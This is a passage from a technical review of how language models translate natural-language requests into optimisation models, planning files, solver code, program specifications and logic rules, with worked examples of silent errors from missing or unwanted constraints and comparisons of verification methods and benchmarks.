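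Opt-Verifier's prompts for writing the model and for revising it after each check share a blind spot, because they all say to use $\leq$ even where the request demands a strict inequality. The fishery wants fewer sled dog trips than truck trips, which for whole trips means $s \leq t - 1$. Because of this instruction, the published model has $s \leq t$, which permits equal numbers, and a revision is unlikely to restore the strict rule. The error does no harm with the given figures, because the best plan has ten truck trips and no sled dog trips.

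But the objection doesn't fully hold, because Opt-Verifier used GPT-4o-mini both to write formulations and to check them, and still doubled its average score. Asking the model a different question, such as what constraints a maximum-flow problem usually has or whether a described plan makes sense, can bring out knowledge that it didn't use the first time.

Using a different model as the auditor doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *SemOPT* compares three judges on programs written by GPT-4.1 Nano. It measures their AUC, the probability that a judge scores a correct program higher than a faulty one, so random guessing would get 0.5.

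| Judge | NL4Opt | Mamo-Complex | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano, the author | 0.596 | 0.701 | 0.611 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.546 | 0.619 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B after training as a judge | 0.744 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

The untrained outsider did worse than the author on all three collections. Training accounted for the difference, so skill at spotting errors seems to matter more here than independence.

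The OptArgus results support the same conclusion. Its auditor, DeepSeek-V3.2, was also one of the 13 models that wrote the faulty outputs, but it wrote only 91 of the 2,084, so other models made nearly all the errors that OptArgus missed. When Li and colleagues replaced the auditor with Qwen3-Max-Preview, the F1 score was almost the same, at 0.598. They don't report detection rates for each model's errors, so their results can't show whether DeepSeek-V3.2 is worse at finding its own. A direct test would have several models write formalisations and then have each model audit all of them.

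### Repair by search

OptArgus stops at the diagnosis. SemOPT goes on to repair the model, using the trained judge from the table above as its guide.

To train the judge, the researchers had a language model write several programs for each problem. Programs whose objective value matched the reference answer counted as correct, and programs that ran but returned another value counted as wrong. The researchers also planted errors in the correct programs to make more wrong ones. For a request $P$ with a correct program $C^+$ and a wrong one $C^-$, training reduces

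$$-\log \sigma\big(R(P, C^+) - R(P, C^-)\big),$$

where $R$ is the judge's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the correct program scores well above the wrong one. A program with a planted error counts as wrong even if its objective value still matches, so the judge can learn about errors that a comparison of values would miss.

SemOPT first writes one program and accepts it if the judge's score is above a threshold. Otherwise it searches for a better one on three levels. The top level is the modelling strategy, which includes the choice of variables, followed by the formulas and then the code. At each level the search picks the option with the highest value of

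$$Q + \omega \sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N + \varepsilon}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average score of the finished programs that came from this option, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. $N_{\text{parent}}$ counts the visits to the level above, $\omega$ controls how much the search favours options it has rarely tried, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. For example, if a strategy that treats carts as divisible keeps producing low-scoring programs, its average falls, and the search goes back and tries a strategy with whole carts. A method that only edits the last line of code might never stop treating carts as divisible.

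| | IndustryOR | Mamo-Complex | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano, plain prompt | 47.6% | 41.4% | 44.4% |
| Trained judge chooses among independent programs | 52.4% | 50.5% | 44.4% |
| Three-level search with a general language model as judge | 59.5% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| SemOPT | 64.3% | 82.9% | 66.7% |
| Best competing method | 59.5% | 80.2% | 63.0% |

The judge alone helped little, because it can't choose a correct program if none of the candidates is correct. Searching on three levels produced better candidates, and the trained judge then added about five points.

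The abstract of *SemOPT* reports an average gain of 7.6% over the strongest competitor on these collections. That figure counts a problem as solved if any candidate is correct. When the judge has to choose the single answer a user needs, the average gain is about 3.7 points.

### When a repair adds an unwanted constraint

A repair that adds a missing condition can restrict the model too much. The corrected canal model in Opt-Verifier is a possible example. The description correctly limits the balance condition to intermediate reservoirs, but the printed formula applies it to "k in the reservoirs", without excluding the first and the last. Read literally, the formula requires reservoir 0 to receive as much water as it sends. In the small example with two canals, no water flows into reservoir 0, so the best flow would drop from 4 to zero. This may only be loose notation, but a program that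 followed the formula exactly would be wrong.

Comparing a model with the usual form of its problem type has a more general risk, because the user may want an unusual form. In the standard travelling-salesman problem, the traveller returns to the start, so the comparison would treat the open route in the earlier courier example as an error, and a repair would add a return trip.

SemOPT's judge can learn to accept unwanted constraints. For example, a workshop program that wrongly requires at least one desk still returns the reference value at 100 labour hours, so it would enter the training data as correct. *SemOPT* also includes a check of 100 problems against reference formulations, with a human audit, and the system beat the strongest trained competitor there too. But the published accuracy comparisons don't separate unwanted constraints from other errors.

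False alarms do more harm if each one triggers an automatic repair. At the rates estimated for OptArgus, about half of the repairs would start from a model that was already correct. ReLoop's rollback guarded against this but also undid good repairs. Showing the proposed change to a person before it takes effect is safer.

### What to show a human reviewer

Li and colleagues recommend OptArgus as an aid to auditing but warn against treating it as a certificate. At the rates above, if 19 of 100 models are faulty, OptArgus catches 11 of them and reports nothing for 77 models, including the other 8 faulty ones. An empty report thus lowers the chance of a fault from 19% to about 10%, so a label such as "verified" would mislead the reviewer.

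OptArgus's report gives an overall judgement, the findings with their evidence, and a suggested order of repairs. The report is written for an analyst, and Li and colleagues didn't test how well people work with it. For a manager, the list of assumptions described earlier can be expanded into a comparison that puts every condition next to the words of the request it came from.

Suppose the workshop manager also mentioned that a school gets ten shelves a week. The translator dropped this and added a requirement for at least one desk. Part of the comparison would look like this:

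| Words in the request | Condition in the model | In ordinary words |
|---|---|---|
| "We have 40 machine hours a week" | $d + s \leq 40$ | Desks and shelves together take at most 40 machine hours |
| "The school gets ten shelves a week" | None | No rule |
| None | $d, s \geq 0$ | The number of desks or shelves can't be negative |
| None | $d \geq 1$ | The workshop makes at least one desk every week |

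An empty cell in the table's second column suggests a dropped condition, and one in the first column marks a condition that the translator added, which may be right or wrong. The table should come from the model that the solver used, because the translator's description of what the code was meant to do could leave out an error in the code.

The reviewer should also see the plan, with units and unused resources. Here the plan is to make 1 desk and 39 shelves a week, which leaves 32 labour hours unused. Neither error is visible in this plan, because one desk looks reasonable and 39 shelves are more than enough for the school. A second plan with different figures can help. If the profit on a shelf falls from 40 to 15, the same model gives a plan of 40 desks and no shelves, and the manager will probably remember that the school needs shelves.

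To judge a suspected error, the reviewer needs the relevant words of the request, the current condition, the proposed change, and the plans before and after that change. For the one-desk rule, the comparison would show that 40 shelves earn 20 more than the current plan. The manager can then decide whether the request was meant to require a desk.

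## Planning problems, program specifications and logical rules

A language model can also translate a request into a planning problem, a specification for a program or a rule in logic. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) reviews 81 papers on such translations and finds that separate research communities describe much the same task, often under different names. The paper defines the task using a criterion for when a formula preserves the meaning of the text and an approximation of that criterion that a program can check. A silent error occurs when a formula passes the program's check but doesn't preserve the meaning. Programs can check different things in different formal languages, so the omissions that go unnoticed also differ.

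### A van that drives on an empty tank

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Its input is usually written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file describes the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects. Preconditions can also compare numbers, and effects can change them, in the numeric version defined in *Lifted Successor Generation in Numeric Planning* (2025).

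Suppose a van has 30 litres of fuel and the direct road to a customer takes 40. A filling station is 10 litres from the depot and 35 from the customer, and refuelling brings the tank to 50. A language model that overlooks the tank might write:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - van ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?v ?from)) (at ?v ?to)
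               (decrease (fuel ?v) (fuel-needed ?from ?to))))
```

The planner can now send the van straight to the customer, where it arrives with −10 litres. The correct action has one more precondition:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - van ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?from) (road ?from ?to)
                     (>= (fuel ?v) (fuel-needed ?from ?to)))
  :effect (and (not (at ?v ?from)) (at ?v ?to)
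               (decrease (fuel ?v) (fuel-needed ?from ?to))))
```

With this version, the van has to refuel on the way and arrives with 15 litres. If it had started with 45 litres, both versions would have allowed the direct trip, so the omission would have done no harm. Writing `>` instead of `>=` would forbid a trip that uses the last litre. Whether the van should keep a reserve is a question for the user.

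In an optimisation model, a single lower bound on a variable applies everywhere. Numbers in PDDL have no bounds, so keeping a van's fuel from falling below zero requires a precondition in every action that burns fuel. If the van also has a crane that runs on the same tank, a language model could include the precondition in `drive` but omit it from the crane's action, which would allow plans that run the crane on an empty tank.

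A missing action is easier to notice than a missing precondition. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025), a planner found no solution to a kitchen task because no action could switch on the microwave, and a language model then worked out which action was missing. Leaving out a precondition never makes a task unsolvable, because it only allows more plans.

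### Solvable but wrong

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the solvable planning problems that language models write also describe the right task. The benchmark pairs 145,918 problem files with text descriptions. The model is given the domain and a description, and writes the problem file. An algorithm then adds every fact the stated goal implies and checks whether the file matches the reference, ignoring object names. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right task, so about 70% were silent errors that could be solved but described the wrong task.

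Later work added more checks. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, accept a problem file only if it fits the domain, a planner solves it, a separate program validates the plan, and a language model finds no mismatch with the description. The validator can't detect a wrong goal, because it checks the plan against the same generated file. With GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, files often passed all these checks, but their agreement with the reference still varied more, especially in problems with numbers or durations. Some of those disagreements may be harmless, because the comparison for such problems is structural and two different files can both be right.

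Neither benchmark would reveal the van's missing precondition, because both supply the domain file. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write that file too. The model gets a summary of the setting and the names of the actions, but no preconditions. In one domain, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs, and the description doesn't mention that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another. Language models often produce plans in which the arm does so.

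PDDLCoder lets a language model write PDDL files, run a planner and revise the files. A second language model reads the resulting plan alongside the original description, without seeing the PDDL, and can point out, for example, that a ring is stuck under another. The final plan runs in a simulation that enforces the true preconditions. On 106 problems from four domains, 89.6% of the plans worked. Earlier translation methods, adapted to the same task, reached at most 45.3%, and language models that wrote the plan directly reached at most 74.5%.

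This is good evidence that a language model can supply many unstated preconditions. But the simulation exposes a missing precondition only if the plan violates it, and the benchmark leaves out numeric quantities such as fuel. *SPAR* (2025), which concerns drones, has a more informative test that runs plans from the generated domain in the correct domain, and vice versa. A plan from the faulty van domain would fail in the correct domain, which suggests a missing precondition. If the translator had written `>` instead, a correct plan that ends with an empty tank would fail in the generated domain, which suggests an unwanted precondition.

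### When the user does state the condition

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, tested what happens when the user adds one explicit condition. They used two classic domains, stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house, and wrote 100 constraints for each, averaging 16 words. A constraint could change the starting state or the goal, or restrict the actions or intermediate states. One requires anyone who moves the red block to move the yellow block next. Reversing a stack of two blocks then takes six actions instead of four, but a translation that omits this constraint still yields the four-action plan, without warning.

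The table gives the percentage of correct plans for the blocks, without and with the added constraint. Z3 is a general solver for logic and arithmetic.

| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the plan itself | 98 → 59 | 92 → 48 |
| Model writes PDDL | 97 → 60 | 65 → 39 |
| The same, revised after error messages | 97 → 60 | 69 → 42 |
| Model writes PDDL, then edits it to add the constraint | 97 → 74 | 66 → 37 |
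| The same, revised after error messages | 97 → 76 | 66 → 44 |
| Model writes code for Z3 | 42 → 24 | 4 → 2 |

Gemini 3 Flash lost 37 points when it wrote PDDL in one go, even though the condition was in the prompt. Error messages didn't help it there, because most of the remaining errors were in meaning. Adding the constraint in a separate edit helped Gemini, perhaps because the model then had only one condition to handle, but not DeepSeek. In the coin domain, Gemini's score fell from 90% to 52% when it wrote PDDL in one go and from 88% to 57% with the separate edit.

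Familiar words also seem to matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced all the names in the blocks domain with meaningless placeholders, adding a constraint cut the scores of the PDDL translations by two thirds or more.

A later version of the language, PDDL3, can state a condition once for the whole plan, which would suit a rule such as "the tank never goes below zero". But Gemini did no better with it (58% in a single attempt), and across models PDDL3 did worst on this type of condition. Each percentage comes from 100 problems, so gaps of a few points mean little. Stronger models have also appeared since the study.

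### Whole numbers in solvers and proofs

The whole numbers in Z3 have no limits in either direction. Suppose we ask whether somebody can pay exactly 7 euros with vouchers worth 3 and 5 euros:

```python
a, b = Ints("a b")
solve(3*a + 5*b == 7)
```

Vouchers of 3 and 5 euros cannot add up to exactly 7 euros. But if the constraints don't say that the numbers of vouchers, `a` and `b`, can't be negative, Z3 finds a solution, for example −1 vouchers of 3 euros and 2 of 5 euros. Adding `a >= 0, b >= 0` makes it report that there is no solution.

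The lack of an upper limit on Z3's integers can also mislead. An `int` in a Java program can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to that number gives −2,147,483,648. For Z3's integers, $x + 1 > x$ is always true. A proof that relies on this would be valid in Z3 but wrong about the Java program.

Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has a type for the natural numbers, which start at zero. Subtracting one natural number from another has to give a natural number, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Suppose a shop should accept an order only if the remaining stock isn't negative, and a language model writes the condition as `0 ≤ stock - order`. Lean accepts a one-line proof that this always holds:

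```lean
example (stock order : Nat) : 0 ≤ stock - order := Nat.zero_le _
```

The condition holds even for a stock of 3 and an order of 5, so it excludes nothing. The correct condition is `order ≤ stock`. In the workshop, restricting the variables to non-negative numbers prevented the error, but here the same restriction hides it. With Lean's integers, 3 − 5 would be −2 and the original condition would work.

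Sometimes Lean does expose the problem. The statement `stock - order + order = stock` is false when `stock` is 3 and `order` is 5, because the left side equals 5. Nobody can prove it without assuming that the order is no larger than the stock, and the failed attempt may lead the author to the missing assumption.

### Specifications that wrong programs satisfy

A postcondition is a condition on a program's result. If it is too weak, a verifier will approve programs that do the wrong thing. Take the request "sort this list of numbers" and the input 3, 1, 2. The obvious postcondition is that the result is in ascending order, but several wrong results satisfy it:

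| Postcondition | A wrong result that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The result is in ascending order | An empty list |
| It also has the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Its numbers also all occur in the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| Each number also occurs as often as in the input | None |

Someone who asks for a sorted list wouldn't think to add that the program must keep all the numbers. As with missing constraints in optimisation, each condition missing from the specification enlarges the set of acceptable programs.

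### Choosing between readings of "positive"

Ambiguous words can also make a specification too weak or too strict. People use "positive" to mean both "above zero" and "zero or more", as Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) point out in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*. Their system, Monty, translates a comment in Java code into an assertion, which is a condition that the program can check while it runs. Suppose a programmer writes "after a withdrawal, the balance is positive". Monty would handle this invented example as follows:

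1. A language model writes five candidate assertions, among them `balance > 0` and `balance >= 0`.
2. Monty rejects candidates that don't compile and runs the others on automatically generated tests. A candidate that crashes counts as having failed. One test withdraws 50 from an account that holds 50. The balance is then 0, so `balance > 0` fails and `balance >= 0` passes.
3. A language model translates each candidate back into English and compares it with the comment, clause by clause and in both directions. It gives a score from −1 to 1. Monty averages eight such scores and drops candidates below 0.6. Both readings of "positive" would probably survive.
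4. Monty keeps the best-scoring candidate that passed its tests and the best-scoring one that failed.
5. If it has one of each, it shows the programmer a case on which they differ, here the withdrawal that leaves 0. If the assertion should accept this case, Monty chooses `balance >= 0`.

Many earlier systems assume that the comment correctly describes the code, so they would choose `balance >= 0`. That assumption is reasonable when somebody is documenting code that works. But if the bank requires a balance above zero, the failed test reveals a bug, and these systems would choose the reading that hides it.

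The table compares Monty with simply taking the model's first candidate. The last column leaves out the tasks for which Monty gave no answer.

| Test set and model | First candidate correct | Monty correct, all tasks | Monty correct, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 416 generated comments, GPT-OSS | 85.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% |
| 416 generated comments, Qwen2.5-Coder | 75.0% | 75.7% | 91.6% |
| 39 handwritten comments, GPT-OSS | 74.4% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
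| 39 handwritten comments, Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.1% | 59.0% | 85.2% |
| 66 deliberately wrong comments, GPT-OSS | 54.5% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| 66 deliberately wrong comments, Qwen2.5-Coder | 16.7% | 7.6% | 22.7% |

With the weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder, most of Monty's gain comes from declining to answer. On the handwritten comments, it gave 23 correct assertions, two fewer than the model's first candidates, but far fewer wrong ones. Strong models have less to gain. On a sample of 96 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 87 times with its first candidate and 88 times with Monty.

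Liu and colleagues conclude from the results for deliberately wrong comments that language models tend to write assertions that look true. A programmer who wants to test a doubtful claim may therefore get back a corrected version without being told that it was changed.

The evaluation is weak evidence of how well step 5 would work with real programmers. A program that knew the reference formula simulated the user, and for each model only nine of the 416 tasks led to a question with a correct assertion among the two choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the comments in this set by describing the reference formulas, so they probably state conditions that a programmer would leave out, which would make them easier to formalize.

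### Rules that allow too much or too little

A rule in logic can allow too much and too little at once. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, use the example of a rule that a car can move forward when the light is green and the road is clear. Their formula for it is

$$(\text{green} \wedge \text{clear}) \Rightarrow \text{forward}.$$

This forces the car to move whenever the light is green and the road is clear, and it also lets the car drive through a red light. The rule that most drivers have in mind is the reverse:

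$$\text{forward} \Rightarrow (\text{green} \wedge \text{clear}).$$

The wording may be loose, but the two formulas differ a lot. Of the eight possible combinations of three yes/no variables, the first formula allows seven and the second allows five, and they share only four. A solver that only checks whether a formula has a solution would report "satisfiable" for both.

Bortolotti and colleagues therefore count the solutions that a generated formula shares with the reference. They call the formula permissive if it allows everything it should and more, strict if it forbids some things it should allow, and incomparable if it does both, as in this example.

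Logical translations also need facts about the world. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give the example "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B." A natural translation is that A is a cube, B is a tetrahedron, and A is to the left of B. A theorem prover can't prove from this that A is not a tetrahedron unless somebody adds the fact that no cube is a tetrahedron. In Zave and Jackson's terms, this fact belongs to the world, $W$. Many collections of translated sentences leave such facts out.

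Here the conclusion does not follow because a condition was omitted, and somebody may notice. But Brunello and colleagues warn that incorrect formulas can also lead to the right yes-or-no conclusion, just as a faulty optimisation model can return the right objective value.

### Ordering formulas by strength

Monty can test its candidates on a program, but a security rule often has to be in place before the system it applies to, so there may be no program to test candidates on. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) instead compares the candidate formulas with one another. One formula is stronger than another if it implies the other but is not implied by it, and a solver can check this.

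One of their examples is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." Three candidate formulas are:

- $A$: every request comes with a certificate and a signed token.
- $B$: every request comes with a certificate.
- $C$: every request comes with some valid credential, which could be a certificate or just an API key (a kind of password for programs).

Here $A \Rightarrow B \Rightarrow C$, which is a simple entailment graph. A formula is sufficient if everything it allows satisfies the rule, so the service can safely enforce it. A formula is necessary if the rule implies it, so customers can safely rely on it. The method looks for the weakest sufficient formula and the strongest necessary one.

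Suppose the service only needs to identify the caller. The first search starts from $A$ and checks at each step whether a weaker formula would be enough. Moving to $B$ adds only the situations in $B \wedge \neg A$, where every request has a certificate but some have no token. A language model classifies these requests as authenticated, so the search moves to $B$. Moving to $C$ would add situations in which some requests have only an API key. The rule doesn't specify whether an API key is enough, so the model rejects $C$ and the search stops at $B$.

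The second search starts from $C$. The rule clearly requires some credential, so $C$ is necessary. It doesn't clearly require a certificate, so this search stops at $C$. What remains unsettled is

$$C \wedge \neg B,$$

which gives the translator a precise question for the user: is an API key alone enough? In the original example, the service must also meet a payment-card standard that demands proof of authorisation for payments. $B$ is then too weak, both searches end at $A$, and there is nothing left to ask.

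If the language model wrongly answers "no", the service gets a stricter rule than it needs, while a wrong "yes" can let a violation through. Acar and Goldweber prove that if every "yes" is right, the selected formula is sufficient, even if the candidates are poor. The method therefore risks adding an unwanted constraint to avoid missing a needed one. That suits security, but in production planning an unwanted constraint could make a workshop lose money every week by requiring it to build a desk nobody wanted.

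One real case is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) rule that all methods in a certain type of interface must have logging enabled. A language model wrote ten candidate versions of the rule. Four accepted an interface with no methods, just as an empty list counts as sorted, while three required at least one method. AWS treats an interface with no methods as a violation, so a majority vote would have chosen a rule that is too weak. The graph method selected the stricter one.

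All the candidates were equivalent for 44 of the 64 AWS rules tested. The table covers the other 20, with each selection judged against an expert's reference and against how AWS treated real configurations.

| How the formula was selected | Matches the reference | Safe but too strict | Too weak | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group of equivalent candidates | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
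| Language model judges each candidate on its own | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The third row uses the same language model as the fourth, so the improvement comes from asking about small differences between formulas. But twenty cases is a small sample, and the other 44 rules don't show whether the method can handle a condition that every candidate leaves out. In theory, the method should report that no candidate is sufficient in that situation, but the program skips this check and assumes that the strongest candidates are sufficient.

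A larger test of 152 statements, including altered versions of the original rules, suggests that this matters. Acar and Goldweber report that at least 149 selections (98%) were safe. But in ten of these cases, the researchers found by hand that no candidate was sufficient, and they counted the ten as if the program had declined to answer. If we count them as failures, at most 139 selections (91%) were safe. This is an upper limit because the researchers inspected only the cases that a language model had flagged.

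### Which warnings exist

Optimisation is unusual in having a message, "unbounded", that can point to a missing condition. Most of the other tools complain only when a condition is too strict:

| Setting | Sign of a condition too many | Sign of a missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | "Infeasible", or a worse result | "Unbounded", in some cases |
| Planning | No plan, or a longer one | None |
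| Constraint solving | "Unsatisfiable", in some cases | None |
| Program specifications | A correct program fails | None |
| Security rules | The rule rejects a legitimate configuration | None |
| Background facts in logic | A contradiction, in some cases | An expected conclusion doesn't follow |

The user can make up for some of the missing warnings by testing a case that should be rejected. For the sorting specification, that case is a program that always returns an empty list. For the stock condition in Lean, it is a stock of 3 and an order of 5, and for the logging rule, it is an interface with no methods. If the specification or rule accepts the bad case, it is too weak.

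For the van, we can replace the goal with `(< (fuel van) 0)` and run the planner. With the faulty action, the planner succeeds even if the van starts with 45 litres and the normal plan is correct, because the van can drive to the customer and back. With the correct action, no such plan exists. The planner may time out before establishing that, so a timeout doesn't prove that the precondition is there.

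## Measuring how often a translator errs

An organisation choosing a translator will want to know how often each one omits or miswrites a condition. Published error rates are hard to compare because studies count different things as errors. Some studies check only whether the generated code runs, and others check whether the optimal value it finds matches the reference answer. A stricter test compares the generated constraints one by one with those of a reference model. The strictest test checks whether the two models are equivalent, meaning that they permit the same solutions and rank them in the same order.

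Matching constraints one by one gives two scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of the translator's constraints that are also in the reference, $FP$ the number that aren't, and $FN$ the number of reference constraints that the translator left out.

The table shows the measures for three translations of the workshop problem. The reference has four constraints: the machine limit, the labour limit, $d \geq 0$ and $s \geq 0$. The code runs in a tool that leaves variables free by default.

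| Translation | Runs | Value at 100 hours | Value at 150 hours | Precision | Recall | Permitted plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without $d, s \geq 0$ | Yes | Right | Wrong | 2/2 | 2/4 | Too many |
| With $d \geq 1$ instead of $d \geq 0$ | Yes | Right | Wrong | 3/4 | 3/4 | Too few |
| Correct, with $s \leq 40$ added | Yes | Right | Right | 4/5 | 4/4 | The same |

The third translation's extra constraint changes nothing, because the machine limit and $d \geq 0$ already keep shelves at 40 or fewer, but the translation still loses precision. Only the last column is correct for all three translations.

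### Code that runs and values that match

AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues chose not to compare methods by how often their code runs, because a short, irrelevant program can run without errors and a method can fix a crash by deleting the part that caused it. At best, this measure detects only the omissions that make the problem unbounded.

How often a program runs but gives the wrong answer depends on the problems. In *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), the solver reported "optimal" for 4,602 of 6,171 generated programs, and 338 of those (7.3%) had the wrong value. In *MM-OptBench* (2026), whose problems combine text with images, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote runnable code for about 92% of the problems but failed on roughly half of the benchmark. On ReLoop's retail problems, 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs ran, but only 0.5% returned the right value.

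Comparing optimal values is stricter, but it misses any omitted condition that isn't binding with the test figures. It can also reject a correct model. *SOVER* (2026) gives the example of equivalent models whose objectives are scaled differently. For instance, one workshop model might report a profit of 1,600 euros and another 160,000 cents.

Some benchmarks give partial credit for a near miss. *NLData2Opt* scores a program that returns the value $O$ when the reference is $A$ (and not zero) by

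$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{O - A}{A}\right|\right).$$

Without the non-negativity constraint, the workshop model at 150 labour hours would produce a plan with minus 15 desks and still score $1 - 300/1600 = 0.81$. The best average score of 0.77 in that benchmark therefore doesn't mean that 77% of the models were right.

A better use of the same run is to check the returned plan against the reference's conditions. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) explains silent failures this way. A plan that breaks a reference condition shows the generated model permits too much, while a valid plan that falls short of the best value suggests it permits too little. A plan for minus 15 desks would be a failure of the first kind, and the plan with one unnecessary desk would be a failure of the second. At 100 hours both models still pass, because both return the correct plan.

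### How many checks a faulty model survives

Suppose a condition binds in 20% of realistic data sets. A model that omits it returns the right value on any one of them with probability 0.8. If the data sets are independent, it passes ten checks with probability

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107,$$

or about 11%. It takes 21 checks to bring this below 1%. Ten similar data sets are worth much less than ten independent ones: the faulty workshop model would pass in ten successive weeks that each had between 80 and 110 labour hours.

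The same effect makes published error rates too low. Suppose a translator omits the condition from 10% of its models, and each test problem has one set of figures with a 20% chance that the condition binds. Value matching then detects the omission in only $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$ of cases. The 20% is invented, but hidden omissions are common. In the ORSMT tests, value matching missed more than half of the deletions that mattered.

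In an expert audit, Zhang and colleagues found no fault in 30 programs with matching values. If 5% of all such programs had a hidden fault, a random sample of 30 would contain none about 21% of the time, since $0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$. The audit is good evidence against a high rate of hidden faults on those problems, but not against a rate of a few per cent.

To fix this, the tester solves the reference model with and without the suspected condition and keeps only data sets on which the two optimal values differ. At 150 labour hours, the optimal value is 1,600 with the condition and 1,900 without it, so a single run is enough to detect whether the condition is missing.

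However, a translator that made every variable non-negative would pass all such tests. Each test therefore needs to be paired with one in which the condition should not apply and adding it would change the answer, just as the selectivity score for everyday questions required both versions of each scenario. The workshop can be paired with the firm with the overdraft, because the firm's best plan lets its bank balance fall to −20,000 euros.

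The problem generator in *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) already varies this condition by randomly choosing whether variables can take both signs, only nonnegative values, or only nonpositive values. The paper's hard test set uses variables that can take both signs, one of four features that had caused trouble for the researchers' base model. These problems are written as formulas, though, so a test of translators would need to vary the condition in problems written in ordinary language.

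### Matching constraints one by one

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, used precision and recall to compare GPT-5 with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek Math 7B. They gave each model four problems with six prompts, so each wrote 24 formulations. One of their examples shows why they didn't rely on the optimal value. A language model formulating the problem of assigning aircraft to routes included two of the four reference constraints and added one that wasn't in the reference. Its precision was 2/3 and its recall 2/4, yet the optimal value was correct.

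According to the published results, GPT-5 missed at least one constraint in 5 of its 24 formulations, but the optimal value matched in all five. One of the five was for the diet problem, where GPT-5's recall was 0.40 for one prompt in the results, although its scores on that problem are described as perfect in the discussion. The other four were for a problem about scheduling aircraft landings, where GPT-5 only partly enforced the minimum time between two landings.

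The value didn't change because the separation rule has no effect on the sample data. The three aircraft have target landing times of 4, 8 and 14, and no pair needs a gap of more than 4, so all three can land on time and the penalty is zero with or without the rule. If the second aircraft's target were 5, one time unit after the first, a model without the rule would return too low a penalty.

DeepSeek Math omitted the non-negativity constraints from the diet problem with three of the six prompts, but the computed value was right each time. Refai and Ahmed solved the models with Gurobi, whose default lower bound of zero for variables may have supplied the missing condition.

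Recall fails to detect a missing condition only when the reference omits it too. In that case, a translator that correctly adds the condition loses precision. Harmless additions also lower precision. Llama scored 0.66 on several versions of a packing problem partly because it stated that yes/no variables can't be negative, which their domain already guarantees.

Evaluators also have to decide whether a miswritten constraint counts as a match. If the labour limit uses two hours per shelf instead of three, it has the right form but the wrong meaning. Refai and Ahmed therefore also evaluate matched constraints at 100 random points and measure how much the results differ. For 10 desks and 30 shelves, the two versions of the labour limit give 70 and 100 hours.

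*NLData2Opt* includes a much coarser structural score, which counts the sets, parameters, variables, constraints and objectives in each model and ignores what they contain. In AMPL, the modelling language the paper uses, `var d;` and `var d >= 0;` each declare one variable, so leaving the bound out of the declaration wouldn't lower the score.

### What the OptiMUS percentages count

An early count of missing constraints comes from the 2024 paper on OptiMUS, which used GPT-4. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues list "missing constraints" at 36.0% for one collection and 12.6% for another. These are shares of the system's failures, not of all problems, because the researchers scaled the categories of failure to add up to 100%. Multiplying by the failure rate gives a rough share of all problems:

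| Collection | Problems solved | Constraint errors among failures | Constraint errors among all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 78.8% | 36.0% | 7.6% |
| ComplexOR | 66.7% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| NLP4LP | 72.0% | 15.4% | 4.3% |

The researchers used 21 problems from ComplexOR, so 4.2% is about one problem. The category is also broader than its label in the results, since the text defines it to include wrong constraints as well as missing ones. For example, OptiMUS wrongly generated a requirement that a known price be non-negative. The figures therefore don't show how often OptiMUS left out something the user had taken for granted.

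Surveys can also repeat percentages measured on older models. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports that 21–31% of failures are pure coding errors. The OptiMUS analysis has almost exactly the same range, 21.0% to 30.8%, so the survey's figure probably describes GPT-4 in early 2024.

### Testing whether two models are equivalent

*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) reports a separate result for each comparison between a generated model and the reference, instead of a single verdict. Its program first checks that the generated code produces a readable model and looks for a way to pair the model's variables with those of the reference. It then compares the permitted solutions, the order in which the objectives rank them, the optimal values and the sets of best solutions.

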